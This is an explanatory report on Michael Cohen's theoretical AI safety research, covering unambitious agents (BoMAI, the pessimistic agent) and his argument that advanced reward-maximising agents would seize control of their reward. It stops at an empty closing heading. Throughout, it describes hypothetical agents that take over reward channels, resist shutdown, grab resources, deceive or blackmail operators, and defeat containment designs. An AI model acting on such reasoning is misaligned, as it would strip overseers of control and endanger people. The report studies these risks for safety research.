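# Michael Cohen's research on unambitious AI and agents that intervene in their own reward

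## Cohen's question and the theory it starts from

Michael K. Cohen is a computer scientist who studies how very capable artificial agents would behave and how people could keep control of them. He argues that an advanced agent built to maximise reward over a long period would probably take control of whatever delivers the reward, and would push people aside to keep it. He also designs idealised agents to which this argument does not apply. One of these is "unambitious", by which he means that it has no incentive to gain power in the outside world. *Michael Cohen*, a profile page from LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, gives his aim as agents that behave safely "no matter how instrumentally rational they are", meaning however good they become at finding means to an end.

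Cohen took his doctorate in engineering at Oxford with the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also lists him as affiliated with the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed on 16 April 2024. By then he had moved to the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral researcher under Stuart Russell; Oxford Talks' *Michael Cohen* lists him there for a lecture in March 2024. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* still listed him in that post in September 2026, but the page may have been out of date, since it also described a colleague's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. His position at the end of 2026 is therefore uncertain. LawZero also gives his affiliation as Berkeley and does not state what he does for LawZero. His most constant collaborator has been Marcus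 Hutter, of the Australian National University and Google DeepMind, who also supplied the mathematical framework.

### Reinforcement learning and the Bayesian agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training or running a program, called an agent, that picks actions to get as much reward as possible. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, a number meant to measure how well it is doing. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares this to a dog working out which actions lead to a treat. The agent's history is all the actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule for which action to take after any given history.

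Since the same action can have different results, the agent compares policies by expected reward, which is the average total reward across possible futures, weighted by their probability. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two steps away for 0.81. Cohen and Hutter scale the result so that a policy's value lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means the highest possible reward at every step from now on.

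Reinforcement learning appeals to people who want a general-purpose machine because the method stays the same whatever the task. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, divide the method into three steps. The designers construct a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction, write an algorithm that learns to maximise expected reward, and make sure that doing the task brings more reward than anything else the agent could do. If the last step succeeds, a good enough learner will do any task the designers choose to reward, and most of Cohen's work concerns what happens when that step fails.

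To reason about a learner far better than any that existed, he uses Bayesian agents. Cohen described his main tool to the Center for AI Policy, in a 2024 interview, as "keeping track of a list of hypotheses about what's going on". Each hypothesis is a world-model: a rule that gives the probability of every possible next observation and reward, given the history and the action the agent takes. The agent starts with a prior weight on each world-model, and the weights add up to 1. After every step it multiplies each weight by the probability which that world-model had given to what actually happened, and rescales so that the sum is 1 again. In symbols, with ν for a world-model and h for the history,

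w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) × P(h | ν).

If two world-models start with equal weights, and one gave the latest reward a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.3, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. These updated weights are called the posterior. To plan, the standard Bayesian agent calculates each policy's expected reward under every world-model, averages the results by posterior weight, and follows the policy with the highest average.

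AIXI, which Hutter set out in 2005, is a Bayesian agent of this kind. Its hypotheses include a world-model for every way the world could behave that a computer program could simulate, and shorter programs get more prior weight. No real computer could run it, since the list of hypotheses is infinite and checking even one may mean simulating the whole world. Cohen and his co-authors work with agents of this kind anyway because they argue that nobody can prove anything about an informal idea like "future AI", and that analysis can't be rigorous until someone replaces it with a definite algorithm, such as AIXI. An agent with perfect inference and planning also can't misbehave because it reasons or plans badly, so whatever goes wrong must come from its objective or its situation. However, a theorem about AIXI or its relatives applies to a machine that someone could build only to the extent that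 the machine resembles them.

### Taking control of the reward

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) consider a version of AIXI whose rewards are entered by a person at a keyboard. One of AIXI's world-models is the hypothesis that reward depends on which key is pressed on a certain computer. This is true, so the posterior will probably come to concentrate on it. Under that hypothesis, the best plan is to take control of the keyboard, enter the maximum reward for as long as possible, and stop anyone from interfering, including the people who built the system, rather than to do the task well. If AIXI has any course of action that would achieve this, it will find it and take it.

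This behaviour is called reward hijacking, wireheading or reward tampering, among other names; this report uses "reward intervention" for all of them. The idea is older than Cohen's work. He and his co-authors credit Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau with showing in 2011 that AIXI eventually degenerates in this way, and they conclude that nobody could rely on AIXI to solve whatever task they set it. On their account, this is not a malfunction, because the agent was built to maximise reward and seizing the source of reward is the correct way to do that.

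Specifying the reward more carefully would not solve the problem in the keyboard case. Even a flawless reward rule has to reach the agent through some physical process, and an agent with enough power over the world has power over that process too. This differs from the many cases collected by Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, in which programs satisfied their objective as written but not as intended. Cohen and colleagues grant that every one of those cases could be read as a careless specification.

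The weak point is the claim about the posterior. As long as nobody tampers with the keyboard, the hypothesis that reward follows the keys predicts exactly the same rewards as the hypothesis that it follows success at the task, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. Cohen returned to this problem in 2022, when he distinguished proximal from distal models.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 for what Cohen and his co-authors call the instrumental convergence thesis, which they summarise as the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power. They define power as "a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals". Money, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with nearly anything, so we can expect a capable agent to want them even if we don't know its goal. A reward maximiser is an especially clear case, because it can always make its supply of reward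 a little more secure. But the thesis describes only a tendency, so there can be exceptions. Cohen's first safety paper was an attempt to construct one, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that cares only about reward within a short episode and cannot affect the outside world until the episode is over.

### The danger of exploring

A reward maximiser can also do harm before it has learned enough to plan anything. It has to try actions to learn how its environment works, and some of them cannot be undone. Much of RL theory sets this problem aside by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens without that assumption and reached a pessimistic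 conclusion.

Their theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the value of the best possible policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero. Both policies are compared from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a pit with no way out counts as optimal, because no policy would do better from there. This guarantee is undemanding by the standards of RL theory, which makes the result more striking.

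The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever after. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen at some point or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent never again gets recognisable opportunities to bring it about with some fixed minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it ends up in a condition where it could not destroy itself if it tried, which Cohen and his co-authors call incapacitation. The word makes more sense when applied to a person. Psychiatric wards restrict access even to pens, and someone with no means at all of self-harm has lost many other abilities too.

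The proof goes through a lemma that such an agent must "try everything", again and again.

1. Pick any computable way of behaving for some number of steps, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose that the agent tries the behaviour in that situation only finitely often, say nine times.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one exactly until the tenth try, and from then on pays maximal reward for ever. A program could simulate it, so the guarantee has to hold there as well.
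3. The tenth try never comes, so the agent has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way in both.
4. In the imaginary environment, one more try would have been worth 1, the highest possible value. By No Heaven, the value of what the agent does instead stays below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

So the agent tries the behaviour infinitely often. If each try has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving ten thousand tries is at most about 1 in 22,000.

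The theorem's conclusion follows from requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, however far-fetched. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea and accepted that he might be missing something wonderful, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test it. The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it does not apply to agents that lack the guarantee, which include every RL system in practical use. It does apply to the main agents that theorists had designed to have the guarantee, including Cohen's own 2019 agent, Inq.

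AIXI lacks the guarantee too, and can stop exploring. The paper gives a small example in which an agent chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to the date never coming and 1/4 to its having come already, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later dates, giving each less than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455, so it takes the safe action from then on. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, given the alternative, but an agent that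 gives up early may have missed something much better that was perfectly safe.

Their solution is to have a mentor do the exploring. The mentor, who may be a human or an existing policy that people already trust, chooses the action whenever the agent is exploring. The agent, Mentee, defers to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching, measured by how far its posterior would shift. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. The authors prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the value of Mentee's policy ends up at least as high as the mentor's. This guarantee is much weaker than optimality, but Mentee can meet it without trying everything. The approach assumes that the mentor will not stumble into disaster, but not that the mentor could recognize a disastrous plan on sight.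 The authors consider recognition the harder requirement, because people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because such complicated and unfamiliar sequences would never occur to them.

They also tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid, where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7% of steps. Mentee's lead over the other agents is unsurprising, since only it had access to someone who knew the traps, so the more useful finding is that it beat its mentor. The authors point out that Mentee is still not safe overall, because it may generalise badly and walk into a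 trap when it acts on its own, and nothing stops it from taking over its reward if it learns how. BoMAI and the pessimistic agent, which judges plans by the worst of its plausible world-models, both keep the mentor and add other protections.

### Proofs, arguments and experiments

The "Curiosity Killed" theorem and Cohen's main results about BoMAI and the pessimistic agent are proved from stated assumptions, so the remaining dispute is whether a machine that people could build would meet those assumptions. In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued, without a proof, that advanced agents would intervene in their own reward. They defend some of their assumptions only as likely, and a critic can reject the conclusion by finding any of the assumptions implausible. Even if all the assumptions hold, the conclusion applies to only one category of agents, and Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that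 the argument doesn't predict which agents people will build.

Experiments on trained models, by contrast, show what particular systems did in particular conditions. One clear case is enough to show that reward intervention can happen in practice. If a model leaves its reward alone, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have had no incentive to interfere or may only have lacked the ability.

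## Proofs about two idealised safe agents

Cohen and his co-authors published papers on BoMAI and the pessimistic agent in 2020. Both agents are Bayesian and have a human mentor. BoMAI works in a sealed room, while the pessimistic agent may act in the open world.

### BoMAI's sealed room

In the design by Cohen and colleagues, BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door and a human operator inside. BoMAI acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the computer then fills the rest of the episode with empty observations and rewards of 0 before the door opens. A new episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

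BoMAI gives no weight to any reward after the current episode. Suppose it could persuade the operator to go out and build it an army of robots. The operator would have to leave the room first, and by then every reward in the episode would be final, so BoMAI would gain nothing. If the operator left early, BoMAI would lose reward. An ordinary RL agent would benefit from the robots because it counts later rewards. BoMAI can still benefit from influencing the operator inside the room, so the claim is only that it has no use for power outside.

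This requires a room that no information can leave while the door is closed. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum in each gap. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and explosives destroy the installation if air leaks into a gap. They think a nation or a large company could afford it. Cohen had earlier described a similar box in the comments on his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), where he offered prizes for good criticism. One commenter objected that a superintelligent agent might understand physics better than its builders and find a channel they had never considered. Cohen accepted that the guarantee rests on an assumption about physics, but thought the assumption extremely likely.

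### Reward in the computer's memory

The room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI acts on its world-model, which may be wrong. It could have an operator model, in which reward is the number the operator enters, or a memory model, in which reward is the number the computer's memory holds later on. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have predicted every reward equally well. Under the memory model, though, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting something that would change that memory after he left, so it would have a reason to influence the outside world.

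Since the evidence does not distinguish between the two, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour the operator model from the start. Each world-model is a program with two working memories, one of ℓ cells for use during an episode and an unlimited one for use between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Ten extra cells divide the prior weight by 1,024 if β = 0.5 and by ten billion if β = 0.1.

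The operator model can keep the outside world frozen during an episode and simulate what happened there afterwards, when memory is unlimited. The memory model has to compute what will happen outside before it can output the reward, using only the ℓ cells, so it should need more of them. In their 2021 journal paper, Cohen and colleagues also penalise each program for its number of internal states, because doubling the states adds as much memory as one more cell.

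### What the theorems establish about BoMAI

The theorems rest on two assumptions. One, Prior Support, is that BoMAI gives some prior weight, however small, to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. This assumption also makes BoMAI, like AIXI, impossible to run on real computers.

The mentor is a second person, who chooses BoMAI's actions for a whole episode at a time. Like Cohen's agent Mentee, BoMAI is likelier to call on the mentor the more it expects to learn. In all other episodes it takes its single most probable world-model and follows the plan that earns the most reward in it. The limited exploration theorem bounds the mentor's work. If p is the probability of calling the mentor in a given episode, the expected sum of p² over all episodes is at most

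η × Ent(w) / (w(π) × w(μ)).

Here η sets how readily BoMAI explores, Ent(w) measures its initial uncertainty, and w(π) and w(μ) are the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment. As with Mentee, the sum is finite because the agent has only a finite amount to learn.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI reaches human-level reward. With probability 1, its expected reward in an episode is, in the limit, at least as high as the mentor's. They expect, but do not prove, that it would do vastly better than the mentor, because it would draw every conclusion that its observations support.

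The safety result is called eventual benignity. A world-model is benign if an episode's reward does not depend on what BoMAI's actions in that episode do to the outside world. The operator model is benign and the memory model is not. The theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI's most probable world-model is benign in every episode after some point. The proof needs the Space Requirements assumption, which is that a sufficiently accurate world-model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate world-model needs. BoMAI's most probable world-model eventually becomes accurate about the results of what BoMAI actually does. With a small enough β, it also probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate world-model needs. By the assumption, a world-model that meets both conditions must be benign.

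A small β also lowers the prior weight of the true environment. This weight is in the denominator of the bound on exploration, so a safer BoMAI may need the mentor for much longer.

Cohen and colleagues defend the Space Requirements assumption with intuition and a small comparison of existing RL agents. The assumption could fail because the operator is part of the room. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, won one of Cohen's prizes for pointing out that the operator thinks about the future when deciding what to do, so an accurate model of the operator may already contain a simulation of the outside world. Cohen replied that the operator would not imagine everything outside the room that affects later episodes, so a world-model would still need extra computation. They were discussing an earlier assumption about computing time, but the same question arises for memory.

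### Objections to BoMAI

Eventual benignity is a result about the limit, so it does not give the episode from which BoMAI is safe, and BoMAI could do irreversible harm before then. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn from mentor-led episodes that an open door means no more reward. They expect it to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for plans that would have to bring reward during the episode. It is less reassuring about the memory model, which also predicts that leaving early brings zeros and differs only in what it predicts will happen to the record afterwards.

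Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued on the forum that a theorem about the limit proves less than it seems to. Whenever BoMAI acts on a bad world-model and the prediction fails, that world-model loses weight, so it can mislead BoMAI only a finite number of times, even without a special prior, provided that no mistake is fatal. Cohen replied that in his proof BoMAI discards bad world-models without having to test them. That is an advantage of the design, but the theorem as stated would also hold for an agent that became safe by making dangerous mistakes.

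Christiano's other criticism led Cohen to change the prior. The first version penalised computing time during an episode and the length of the shortest program that could write out the world-model, but not the time that program took to run. Christiano noticed that a world-model could therefore consist of the laws of physics plus a table of answers, worked out in advance, for the first N episodes. The table would add only a few bits to the program and avoid nearly all of the time penalty. By his estimate, the penalty would begin to matter only after BB(10¹²) episodes, where BB is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a program can compute. Cohen agreed that this was a problem, and in May 2019 he based the prior on the number of states in the program instead, crediting Christiano. By February 2020 he had replaced this with the penalty on memory.

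BoMAI may also deceive the operator, because it is rewarded for convincing answers, and a correct answer earns more only if the operator can recognise that it is correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can safely tinker with this fault. If a proposed cancer treatment fails, the researchers return to the room knowing more, and can ask for the best argument against the next proposal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who won several of the prizes, was less confident. He argued that an agent optimising for the operator's approval might find bad but extremely persuasive ideas, which the operator would then spread, and that repeated tinkering would give it more chances to do so. Cohen replied that BoMAI has no incentive to cause harm outside the room, so any such harm would have to be accidental.

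The journal paper describes two variants meant to produce correct answers. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other replaces reward with a score for the operator's predictions. If the operator gives an event a probability of 0.8 after talking to the agent, the agent scores ln 0.8, about −0.22, if the event happens and ln 0.2, about −1.61, if it does not. The agent forecasts the outcomes as if its actions could not affect them, so it has no reason to rig them.

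Blackmail worries Cohen and colleagues more. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high reward, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the damage. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by doing nothing once he leaves. But BoMAI's answers are useful only if someone acts on them, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might serve BoMAI's plan without knowing it.

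### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter also use β, but for a different quantity. Their agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. It then finds each policy's lowest value across these models and follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. A larger β includes more world-models and makes the agent more cautious, whereas in BoMAI a smaller β is safer.

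Suppose four world-models have posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. A novel action has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in the three most probable world-models, and a familiar action has values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. At β = 0.95 the agent considers all three, because the weights of the first two add up to only 0.9. The worst case is 0 for the novel action and 0.5 for the familiar one, so the agent chooses the familiar action. At β = 0.5 it considers only the first world-model and chooses the novel action. The standard Bayesian agent, which averages over the world-models, would also choose the novel action, whatever the fourth world-model predicts.

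Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it needs a mentor to learn from. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own best worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, it asks the real mentor to choose the action. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent's own is 0.5 and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, it asks with probability 0.2. It also asks whenever its best worst-case value is 0, which means that every plan might be a disaster.

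Cohen and Hutter prove the same two guarantees as for Mentee. The agent ends up doing at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. Both proofs assume, as BoMAI's results do, that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

### Respecting precedent

The main safety theorem is that, for any event E that has not happened yet, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make E happen for the first time. The designers do not have to define E or even think of it, but a program with the resources of the agent's world-models must be able to detect it.

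1. Let μ be the true environment. Construct a second world-model, μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens and gives a reward of zero for ever after.
2. Until E happens, both make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights never changes. Call this ratio c_E.
3. The posterior weight of the true environment is unlikely ever to fall very far. The probability that it ever drops to a tenth of its prior value, for example, is at most one in ten. So the weight of μ_E probably stays above some minimum as well.
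4. If β is close enough to 1, any world-model above that minimum is among those the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0.
5. The agent therefore chooses an action with a better worst case or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. With c_E = 0.01 and w(μ) = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 at β = 0.9999. At β = 0.95 it is −49, which is no guarantee at all.

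For the real world, w(μ) would start extremely small. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This can raise w(μ) but not c_E, because the ratio stays the same until E happens. Under a prior that favours short programs, c_E is smaller for events that take longer to describe. Designers who cannot describe the disaster they fear would therefore not know how large β has to be.

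A pessimistic agent can behave differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 1/2. The mentor averages 3/4. To do at least as well by its own choices, the agent has to choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. If the mentor made every choice, an observer would probably never become 99% certain that the coin is biased, but with the agent in charge, the observer is guaranteed to reach that certainty eventually.

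This is compatible with the precedent theorem only because the theorem exempts steps that the mentor chooses. When β is very close to 1, the mentor will probably make the choice that takes the observer over the threshold, after the agent's actions have led up to it. So a mentor who would be safe alone may not be safe when an agent has shaped the situation.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) addresses whole histories by having the agent imitate a demonstrator instead of pursuing reward. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its top models of the demonstrator gives, and asks for help with the remaining probability. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability under the imitator has an upper limit, even in a world that never resets.

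An imitator can't be expected to outperform its demonstrator, so Cohen and Hutter still see a use for the pessimistic agent. They also suggest, informally, that pessimism would discourage reward intervention. In the keyboard case, a standard Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out whether reward follows the keys or the operators' satisfaction. The pessimistic agent would value seizing the keyboard at no more than the reward predicted by the satisfaction hypothesis, which is presumably low. They don't claim that this argument is conclusive, and it holds only while the satisfaction hypothesis is probable enough to stay among the top world-models.

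### What such proofs can settle

If its assumptions hold, a single proof refutes the claim that every highly capable agent has an incentive to seek power. A proof also gives critics something specific to criticise. Christiano could show exactly how a table of answers would defeat the first prior, which nobody could have done with a general promise that the agent would be short-sighted. The sealed room looked safe on a causal diagram, and Cohen wrote on the forum that it took him months to notice the memory model.

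Neither design is easy to apply to a trained neural network, which has no explicit prior in which designers can penalise memory and no ranked list of world-models from which to take the worst. Even a close approximation could lose the guarantee. BoMAI, for instance, searches every possible sequence of actions, and Cohen told the forum that a practical version would use a search that needs less computation. He added that any such change would need its own safety analysis, because it might allow "optimization daemons", parts of a system that pursue goals of their own.

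Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, the exhaustive method for playing games such as chess. Minimax was never practical for hard games, but it came before the game-playing program AlphaZero. People can compare minimax and AlphaZero by having them play the same game and seeing which one wins. But to find out whether an approximation of BoMAI is still unambitious, they would have to test it for an incentive it might never have had a chance to act on.

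## The 2022 argument that advanced agents take control of their reward, and the public debate

Until 2022, Cohen's case that a capable agent would seize its reward rested mainly on AIXI, which nobody can build. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued more generally that an agent meeting six assumptions would probably take control of its reward, with catastrophic results. A real machine might meet those assumptions. Cohen explained the argument step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

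### The magic box and the camera

The argument begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, so a badly chosen objective can't be the cause of what follows. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

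The agent eventually has a long record of rewards and at least two models that explain it. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera captures. Other models lie in between, such as one in which reward equals the number sent down the wire from the digit-reading program. As in the keyboard case, the distal and proximal models fit the record equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. An agent that began by treating the distal model as three times as likely as the proximal one will therefore still do so after a million such rewards.

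Cohen took the names from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in philosophy about why a perception is about a distant object rather than the light that reaches the eye. He told Hear This Idea that people who made earlier arguments about AI risk had missed that both models are viable.

### The six assumptions

Cohen presents the assumptions in this order:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays of each game working out what earns points.
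2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it weighs what it could learn from a test against what the test would cost. Cohen does not treat this as certain, since his own pessimistic agent is an exception.
3. The agent has no overwhelming prior bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments that would distinguish the two models are cheap. Cohen thinks this very likely, because a brilliant agent can usually find a cheap experiment.
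5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some course of action would probably give it lasting control of its reward. In the interview, Cohen describes this as taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win. The opponents here are the people who would try to stop it.

A simple calculation shows how the bias, the cost of testing and the agent's time horizon are related. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 per step. If the distal model is true, a test costs the agent one step's reward. If the proximal model is true, the agent can get 1 per step from the test onwards. With N steps left and a probability p that the proximal model is true, testing gains 0.4N with probability p and loses 0.6 with probability 1 − p. The test is worthwhile when

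p / (1 − p) > 1.5 / N.

With five steps left, the agent should test only if p is above about 0.23. With 1,000 steps left, a p of 0.0015 is enough, and with a million steps left, 0.0000015 is enough. An agent with a long future therefore has reason to test hypotheses it considers very unlikely, and only an enormous bias would stop it. The calculation assumes that the agent could keep control of its reward after the test, so the argument also depends on the last two assumptions.

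### From a sheet of paper to a shortage of energy

In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter describe the experiment as putting a piece of paper between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it discards the distal model and then tries to maximise the number the camera records. The University of Oxford gives another version, in which a camera delivers reward when it detects a smile and the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera.

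A covered camera does no harm in itself, but people would notice it and switch the agent off, which would end the reward. Cohen thinks the agent can secure its long-term reward only if it first makes sure that nobody can intervene. He doubts that the argument works for agents that are only somewhat advanced, because an agent that could not stop people from intervening would lose reward by trying.

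The agent would also have reason to keep acquiring resources after it had won. Cohen's example is an agent that could use more energy to raise its probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The gain is tiny, but the agent's objective doesn't penalize energy use, so the agent would take the energy and build better defences against asteroids, cosmic rays and people. The authors conclude that this would leave no energy for human survival, including for growing food.

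One interviewer asked whether the proximal model mattered, since an agent that cared about the number on the box would also want to prevent interference. Cohen agreed that such an agent might seek power. By assumption, though, the number on the box tracks how good the world is, so the result would be good. If the reward were a person's report of how satisfied they were, an agent that accepted the distal model might not want to take over, because the person might not be satisfied if it did.

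### Where the argument is weakest

Cohen says that the argument fails for a program that only plays chess. Its distal model is simply that winning brings reward. Its proximal model has to include the Earth, a computer that simulates the game, and a process in that computer that decides who has won. Cohen thinks the second model is so much more complicated that a rational agent would spend no time on it, and it is hard to see which pawn moves could test it anyway. By contrast, an agent that does general work in the world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little complexity. This is plausible, but the argument depends heavily on how much complexity the proximal model adds, which Cohen judges to be small but does not measure.

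An interviewer suggested that the designers could make the proximal model less plausible by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards were false. Cohen replied that they would need some signal to tell the agent this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a new proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button, and this model would fit the data just as well.

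He did not dismiss the idea, however. The new model is a bit more complicated than the old one, and enough such tricks might lead the agent to ignore proximal models altogether. If each trick halved the model's prior weight, ten would turn even odds into about 1 in 1,000, which in the calculation above would be enough to prevent a test by an agent with 1,000 steps left. Twenty would turn them into about 1 in a million, enough for an agent with a million steps left. But one broader hypothesis, that reward is whatever number the computer ends up counting, would cover every exception at once.

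Another question is why an agent capable of taking over the world would not simply edit its own program or memory. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Hutter co-wrote, had pointed out that a program usually calculates the reward and that an agent may have an incentive to tamper with it. Cohen replied that such tampering would not make people safe. If the agent's world-model equates reward with the value in a certain memory cell, setting that cell to its maximum helps the agent only until someone resets the machine. The agent's best plan is to set the cell and keep people away from it.

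The agent would also gain nothing by erasing its memory of low rewards, because no world-model that fits its experience predicts more reward from forgetting. One interviewer was still unpersuaded, since editing a line of code is much easier than taking over the world and so might happen first. Cohen answered that it would be a poor plan, because people would shut the agent down if they noticed the edit. This reply works for an agent that foresees the shutdown, but one that could edit its code without being able to predict people's response might well make the edit and be shut down.

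Cohen also doubts that other AI systems could keep such an agent in check. If the overseers are reward maximisers that meet the same assumptions, the most advanced agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. This argument does not apply to other kinds of overseers, such as systems that only imitate people. Giving two agents opposite goals would not help for long either. Cohen compares this to two basketball players who shoot from opposite sides and hope that their balls will always collide above the basket. Eventually one player gets an advantage and scores.

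### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the premise that trained agents pursue reward. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), he argued that training uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot might later understand that a button controls its reward and still have no interest in pressing it. Turner accepted that AIXI would take control of its reward, but said he knew of no trained system that becomes AIXI in the limit.

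The interviewers put the objection to Cohen with an analogy. A breeder who always breeds from the best-behaved dog in a litter may get well-behaved dogs that neither know nor care about the selection.

Cohen suggested setting the word "reward" aside. An agent that keeps meeting new games has to learn its goal from something it observes, such as the score. That observation reaches it through a physical process, so the agent can interfere with it. He also found it hard to believe that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. When others say that a program just wants to win at chess, Cohen would say that it has a huge bias towards the distal model, which he thinks means the same thing.

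Some of the disagreement is therefore about words, but some is substantive. People can use the score to learn the rules of a game without wanting to hack the scoreboard. In his reply, Cohen argues convincingly that a versatile agent must pay attention to some signal about its goal, but he does not show that the agent would choose the signal over the task if it could have only one. To make that choice, the agent would have to treat the signal as the final authority on what its goal is.

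Evolution looks like a counterexample to Cohen's view, since it selected people for reproductive success and few of them explicitly aim at it. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can test tendencies only on real lives. Sperm banks, for example, have not existed long enough for evolution to change how people behave. An RL algorithm with a world-model can train a policy on imagined situations and correct it before they arise. This is a real difference, but it matters only for systems trained this way.

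The dispute continued on AI safety forums. *When is reward ever the optimization target* calls for proofs or experiments that would show which RL algorithms Turner is right about, and cites the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of them do optimise for reward. In 2025 Turner added that he had overlooked the effect of training a model on human text before RL. A language model can already have thoughts about reward when RL begins, and RL might reinforce them. He now regards the question as empirical.

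### Five possible remedies

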